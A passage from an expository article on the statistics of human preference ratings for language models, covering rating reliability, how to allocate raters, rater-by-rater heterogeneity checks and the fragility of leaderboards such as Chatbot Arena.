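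A single rating had a reliability of 0.31 for audio and 0.24 for text. With about nine ratings, reliability rose to 0.81 for audio and 0.74 for text, and the difference between audio and text was not significant. The formula gives the number of ratings needed to reach other reliability targets.

| Target reliability | Audio | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 10 |
| 0.80 | 9 | 13 |
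| 0.90 | 20 | 29 |

These numbers depend on which responses a study includes, so nine raters is not a general rule. If some responses are excellent and others terrible, the numerator is large and a few ratings are enough. In two follow-up experiments, Broukhim and colleagues recalculated the text reliability on subsets of 30 prompts and got 0.61 and 0.45 instead of 0.74, with the same raters and about the same number of ratings per response.

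The coefficient also measures something slightly different from what matters in preference learning. It counts leniency as error, although leniency cancels when one person rates both responses. On the 30 prompts where the text figure was 0.45, leniency made up 27% of the error variance for text and 31% for audio. But the coefficient also rises when raters can tell a good response to one prompt from a bad response to another, which doesn't help to choose between two responses to the same prompt.

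That choice was much less reliable. On the same 30 prompts, Broukhim and colleagues split the raters at random into halves and checked whether both halves gave the higher average rating to the same response. The halves agreed on only 54% of prompts in text and 56% in audio, barely above the 50% expected by chance. This unreliability also affects a more prominent result in the paper, that text and audio raters favoured the same response on only 53 of the 100 prompts. Much of that disagreement could come from having too few ratings, although a separate analysis found that the effect of audio did vary between prompts.

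Broukhim and colleagues suggest using a language model's ratings to decide how to allocate human ones. When the model scored the two responses very differently, a single human rating matched the full panel's winner on 76–78% of prompts, compared with about 60% over all prompts. They treat 50% as chance, but the single rating is part of the panel. If nine raters rated independently at random, one rating would still match the panel's winner about 61% of the time, ignoring ties, because it would correlate with the average of all nine at $1/\sqrt{9}$. The method seems useful for finding easy prompts, but the results don't show that two or three ratings are enough for difficult ones.

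### Which allocation suits which question

| Question | Ratings per prompt | Raters |
|---|---|---|
| Do people on average prefer the new model? | One, on as many prompts as possible | As many as possible, with equal workloads |
| Which of several models is best? | One for each model's output | One person judges all the models on a given prompt |
| Which of these two outputs is better? | Around ten or more, depending on how close they are | Different people for each rating |
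| How divided are people over this prompt? | Dozens or hundreds | A broad sample of the relevant population |
| Does one rater differ from the others? | Several, so that raters share prompts | Fewer people, with many judgements each |

For measuring how divided raters are, ten ratings give an estimate of the share preferring one output that has a margin of error of about 31 percentage points either way if opinion is evenly split. A hundred ratings reduce the margin to about 10 points.

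The advice to collect one rating per prompt changes when prompts are expensive. If a new prompt costs $c_{\text{prompt}}$ and a rating costs $c_{\text{rating}}$, the most precise average for a given sum comes from about

$$K = \sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{prompt}}}{c_{\text{rating}}} \times \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{remainder}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}}$$

ratings per prompt, if the number of raters stays fixed. In the example above, the remaining variance is three times the prompt variance. If a doctor charges $10 to write a realistic medical question and a rating costs 50 cents, the formula gives $\sqrt{20 \times 3} \approx 8$. When prompts come free from user logs, one rating each is still best.

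A developer can also combine two designs. If 20 raters make 50 judgements each, each rater could judge 40 prompts that nobody else sees and 10 that everyone sees. The shared prompts would show how much the raters agree, and the developer would estimate the win rate from the other 800. With the variances used above, the standard error would be 2.5 points, compared with 2.4 if all 1,000 judgements were on different prompts.

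## What a rater-by-rater check can and cannot detect

If an analyst knows who made each judgement, they can check whether the result has the same direction for each rater. For this rater-by-rater check, they can calculate each rater's win rate, recompute the overall result without each rater in turn, test whether raters differ by more than chance, or estimate each rater's result with shrinkage towards the average. These methods can give different impressions of the same raters, as a small invented dataset shows.

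### One dataset, several checks

Five raters each compare systems A and B on 50 prompts, and A wins 150 of the 250 comparisons.

| Rater | A's wins | Win rate | Overall win rate without this rater | Win rate after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 70% | 57.5% | 64% |
| 2 | 33 | 66% | 58.5% | 63% |
| 3 | 30 | 60% | 60.0% | 60% |
| 4 | 29 | 58% | 60.5% | 59% |
| 5 | 23 | 46% | 63.5% | 54% |

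Rater 5 seems to prefer B, but 50 comparisons leave a margin of error of about 14 points either way. A stays ahead whichever rater the analyst leaves out, so the result doesn't depend on any one of them. Whether it would hold with five new people is a different question. The leave-one-out results help to answer it through a calculation called the jackknife:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{R-1}{R}\sum_{j}\big(\hat p_{-j} - \bar p\big)^2} \approx 4.1 \text{ points},$$

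where $\hat p_{-j}$ is the win rate without rater $j$ and $\bar p$ is the average of these five rates. With so few raters, the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors either way, from 48.6% to 71.4%. A's lead therefore survives every omission but is not significant when the raters count as a sample.

Leaving out one rater also becomes a weaker check as the group grows. With $R$ raters who each do the same amount of work, removing one can reverse the result only when the overall lead is less than $50/R$ points, which is 10 points with five raters but half a point with 100. In a large group, several like-minded raters could produce the whole lead even though removing any one of them would not reverse the result.

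To test whether the raters differ at all, the analyst can borrow Cochran's Q from meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate studies. *Heterogeneity in Meta-Analyses of Genome-Wide Association Investigations* gives the formula, which for raters becomes

$$Q = \sum_j w_j(\hat p_j - \bar p)^2, \qquad w_j = \frac{n_j}{\bar p(1-\bar p)},$$

where $\hat p_j$ is rater $j$'s win rate, $n_j$ is their number of judgements and $\bar p$ is the overall win rate. If all raters have the same true win rate, $Q$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $R-1$ degrees of freedom, so it averages 4 with five raters. Here it is 7.0, below the 5% threshold of 9.49 (p = 0.14).

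The related statistic $I^2 = (Q - (R-1))/Q$ estimates how much of the observed variation is not due to chance. It is 43% here, between the 25% labelled "low" and the 50% labelled "moderate" in *A comprehensive guide to conduct a systematic review and meta-analysis*. When all raters have the same number of judgements, $I^2$ is also the weight on a rater's own win rate in the earlier shrinkage formula. Shrinkage moves rater 5 from 46% to 54%, so the apparent dissenter now seems to prefer A. The new estimate is still uncertain by at least 9 points either way, so we don't know which option rater 5 really prefers.

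A mixed-effects model can test for differences between raters and shrink each rater's estimate toward the overall average in one step, even when raters label different numbers of items or share prompts. For example, *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) adds rater-specific parameters to a Bradley-Terry model to smooth labels on mental-health questions while keeping differences between raters.

A rater-by-rater check can detect only the kinds of difference that its model allows to vary between raters. *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Statistical Programming* (2025) gives each rater an intercept, which measures leniency. A model with only that term can't show that one rater favours a particular system. Detecting this also requires a slope for each rater, which estimates the difference between that rater's scores for the systems.

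In *Natural Language Inference with Mixed Effects* (2020), rater slopes added nothing to a model that already had rater intercepts, which suggests that those raters differed mainly in how they used the scale. But judging whether one sentence follows from another depends less on taste than comparing chatbot answers does. In *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), a reviewer could be strict on graded items and lenient about flagging serious failures, so one leniency adjustment per reviewer would not have worked.

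### What 50 judgements per rater can show

Suppose that all five raters truly prefer A 60% of the time. Chance alone will spread their observed win rates over about 16 points on average. Each rater has a 5.7% chance of showing a majority for B, so the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - (1 - 0.057)^5 \approx 0.26.$$

An analyst who requires every rater to favour A would therefore reject this result about one time in four. The check also often misses real disagreement, because a rater whose true rate of preferring A is 45% will still show a majority for A about one time in five.

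To separate a 60% rater from a 50% rater at the usual 5% threshold with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference), an analyst needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.5)}{(0.6 - 0.5)^2} \approx 385$$

judgements from each. The next table compares this with two related questions.

| Question | Power with 50 judgements per rater | Judgements per rater for 80% power |
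|---|---|---|
| Do a 60% rater and a 50% rater differ? | 17% | 385 |
| Does a 45% rater prefer B? | About 10% | About 780 |
| Do five raters differ at all, if their true rates average 60% with a standard deviation of 8 points? | 39% | About 180 |

The last row uses Cochran's Q. *Heterogeneity in Meta-Analyses* calls this test grossly underpowered when there are very few studies and notes that researchers usually apply a 10% threshold. In this example, the looser threshold raises the power only from 39% to 50%. *Evolution of Heterogeneity (I2) Estimates and Their 95% Confidence Intervals* notes that power depends on both the number of trials and the precision of each, and the same is true of raters. Five raters with 180 judgements each and 18 raters with 50 each both give about 80% power for roughly 900 judgements. The larger group is usually better because it also covers more people.

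A sign test, which counts only the direction of each rater's preference, doesn't help much. Even if all five raters favour A, the two-sided p-value is $2 \times 0.5^5 = 0.0625$, which is above the 5% threshold. With six unanimous raters, it would be 0.031.

Five raters can still be enough to detect an average effect. In a simulation in *Roleplay-doh* (2024), five judges gave 80% power to detect whether expert-written principles improved simulated patients. That figure depends on the expected size of the improvement, and it doesn't mean that five judges are enough to detect differences between judges. Having few raters can also weaken a test of the average. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) varied the number of raters from 3 to 75, keeping 100 documents and three judgements per summary, and power dropped sharply when there were few raters.

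### What more judgements cannot cure

If 20% of people would prefer B to A, five randomly chosen raters include none of them $0.8^5 \approx 33\%$ of the time. Collecting thousands more judgements from the same five won't reveal the missing group. It takes 14 raters for a 95% chance of including at least one person who prefers B. Even if the analyst knew each rater's preference exactly, they could infer little about the size of the minority from agreement among five. If 45% of people preferred B, five random raters would still all prefer A 5% of the time.

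A rater-by-rater check cannot detect a bias that all raters share equally, because it only looks for differences between them. In OpenAI's 2019 summarization project, many raters seem to have rewarded copied sentences. If all of them had done so equally, their win rates would have matched, Q would have been near its chance value, and leaving out any one rater would not have changed the result.

Methods that judge raters by their agreement with the majority can reward a bias that most raters share. *am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) ranks models with the extended Bradley-Terry model but allows a rater's precision to be negative. A negative value means the rater tends to choose the lower-ranked model, and the method can warn or exclude that person. It first sets aside raters with too few judgements, which is sensible because their estimates would be unreliable. But it assumes that most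 raters are careful, and gives higher precision to those whose choices fit the overall ranking more closely. If most raters reward length, a careful rater who prefers short answers may look incompetent.

An analyst can look for a bias that raters share by comparing votes with properties of the answers instead of comparing raters with each other. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) does this with about 137,000 votes from a French government-backed website, covering 116 models. It estimates how length, formatting and language relate to votes while accounting for which model wrote each answer. Many of these associations overlap, so an analyst who examined only length might attribute to it an effect that is partly due to formatting. Even a clear association between length and votes wouldn't show that voters are wrong to like longer answers.

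If each rater judges only one seed or set of prompts, more judgements from the same raters won't separate rater effects from seed or prompt effects. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, differences between fortnightly batches explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, and adding the raters' identities raised this to 16.2%. Unless raters' batches overlap, a change of rater could therefore look like a change in the agent. The paper recommends giving part of every batch to two raters, keeping at least one rater across all batches and estimating rater effects within batches.

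Adding raters helps to find dissenters but, like testing many groups, produces more false alarms. With 100 raters who make 50 judgements each, an analyst could correct for this by dividing the 5% significance threshold by 100. However, the chance of detecting that a rater at 45% differs from the 60% average would then fall from about 50% to 8%. Running one test for the whole group and shrinking the individual estimates toward the group average is usually better than investigating everyone who appears to dissent.

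### How few votes can change a ranking

Some public rankings depend on remarkably few judgements. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, looked for small sets of votes whose removal would change the leader. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so they used a shortcut:

1. Fit a Bradley-Terry model to all the votes.
2. Estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between two closely ranked models.
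3. Remove the votes that contribute most to the gap.
4. Fit the model again to see whether the order has changed.

The final step confirms every reversal the search finds, but the search can miss some. The next table gives results for human votes and, for comparison, basketball games.

| Ranking | Votes or games | Number removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
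| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |

In both Chatbot Arena votes, a GPT-4 preview had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd and 45th respectively. Removing the two votes put that preview ahead of another GPT-4 preview. Chatbot Arena also publishes a ranking that lets models share a place when their confidence intervals overlap. Removing 29 votes changed which models shared first place in that ranking.

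These are worst cases. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the votes, about 575, the top model in Chatbot Arena stayed first in 77 of 100 trials, and the leader of every other ranking stayed first in all 100. A reversal caused by two votes shows that the top models were almost tied, so choosing the wrong one would be a small mistake. The basketball result supports this reading because it shows that a ranking can be fragile even when no raters are involved.

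Huang and colleagues removed individual votes. Leaving out a rater removes all of that person's votes, which may partly cancel out, so we can't infer from the 0.003% how many people a ranking depends on. For a simple win rate, finding the worst case requires no special method. In the example with five raters, removing any one rater can't give B a majority, because that would require removing 51 of A's 150 wins and no rater made that many judgements.

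MT-bench's ranking was the most stable in the table. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert raters and carefully designed questions may explain this, but MT-bench also compares only six models, which can leave larger gaps between them. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, shows how much such gaps matter using MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each comparison. In the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too, the crowdworkers and experts chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Yet both groups ranked the dataset's six models in the same order.

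The ranking stayed stable partly by luck. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the models' win rates, and the changes had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, while two neighbouring models were only 0.8 points apart. Jha estimates a 38% chance that those two would swap places. For models spread evenly over the same range, the chance that at least one would change rank is 28% with six models, 86% with ten and almost 100% with twenty.

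Jha trusts these figures partly because resampling the real comparisons also gave 28% for six models. This match is weaker support than it appears, because the real models were not evenly spaced, and applying Jha's formula to their actual gaps gives about 60%. The general point still holds, because a ranking of a few well-separated models can hide disagreements that would reorder a crowded one.

Careless votes can also change models' rankings. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, replaced 10% of the votes in a Chatbot Arena dataset with random ones. Of the three models they followed, two moved five places and one didn't move. None of the three appeared in many comparisons, which made their rankings easier to change.

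Some evidence suggests, however, that a small group of raters can recover the broad order of models. *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) ranked image models using random subsets of its raters. With four raters, the rank correlation with the full group's results exceeded 0.8 for every skill tested. But each subset was part of the full group, which raises the correlation, and a value of 0.8 still allows neighbouring models to swap places.

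### Do individual users really rank models differently?

Results for individual raters are also hard to interpret in Chatbot Arena. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked 20 models separately for each of 115 users with at least 25 votes, using both Bradley-Terry and Elo, a chess rating system that adjusts two competitors' scores after each result. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall one was 0.43 with Elo and 0.04 with Bradley-Terry. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking fails most users.

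The data are too sparse to support that conclusion. Users submitted 59 prompts on average, so a typical user judged each model about six times. A win rate based on six votes has a chance error of about 20 points. If the models' true win rates had a standard deviation of 15 points, a typical user's win rates would have an expected correlation of only about $15/\sqrt{15^2 + 20^2} = 0.6$ with the true ranking, even if all users had identical tastes. For a user with 25 votes in total, the expected correlation would be about 0.43.

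How much users' rankings appear to differ also depends on the scoring method. Elo starts every model at the same score and changes it gradually, which works somewhat like shrinkage. Bradley-Terry without shrinkage can give extreme scores to models that win or lose all of their few comparisons. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Elo smooths away real differences in taste, but Bradley-Terry may equally be magnifying noise. A direct test would fit each user's ranking to half of their votes and check whether it predicts the other half better than the overall ranking does.

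There is some evidence of systematic differences between users. For 18 users held out of training, a model that used the topics and style of a user's prompts predicted Elo scores with 35% less error than the average user's scores did. But users choose their own prompts on Chatbot Arena, so this result can't separate taste from subject matter. A user who asks mostly about programming may favour a chatbot because it programs well, and everyone else might choose the same answers to those prompts.

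Grouping raters gives each estimate more votes. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) fitted separate Arena rankings to 388 subpopulations and found that rankings by language predicted their groups' votes better than the global ranking did. Rankings by task had no similar advantage. The language result is better evidence of real differences than 115 sparse individual rankings, although people who write in different languages also ask different questions.

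### Why the check is still worth running

Despite these limits, the check takes almost no extra work once the judgements have been collected, and it is good at detecting when a result depends heavily on one rater. Suppose one rater makes 120 of 200 judgements and prefers A 70% of the time, while the others together prefer A 45% of the time. The overall win rate for A is 60%, but it falls to 45% without that rater. The claim that raters prefer A therefore depends mainly on one person's judgement, which is clear without a statistical test.

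The check can also find careless raters whose individual mistakes look harmless. *An Evaluation Protocol for Generative Conversational Systems* (2020) reports 54 cases where a rater chose a clearly worse chatbot response, all from seven raters. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking for apathetic users by comparing the model rankings that their votes imply, because a single careless vote is hard to tell from honest disagreement.

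Sometimes the check is reassuring. The raters in *Spot The Bot* (2020) had to identify which participants in a conversation were chatbots, so the researchers could measure each rater's accuracy. When they removed every rater who scored below 75%, the rankings remained stable. This test is more demanding than leaving out one rater because it removes a whole group that might share the same weakness.

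Removing a few raters won't always solve the problem. The inconsistency measure that Ghafouri and colleagues used for PluriHarms did not separate raters into a reliable majority and a small unreliable group. The measure has flaws, but if inconsistency does vary gradually, any cut-off for excluding raters will be partly arbitrary.

All of these checks require developers to store an anonymous identifier with each judgement. HelpSteer2's scores were published without rater identities, so Jha could not include them in the comparison of experts and crowdworkers. A developer who keeps the identifiers can publish each rater's number of judgements and win rate with its margin of error. Readers can then see whether an apparent dissenter made 500 judgements or only 20.
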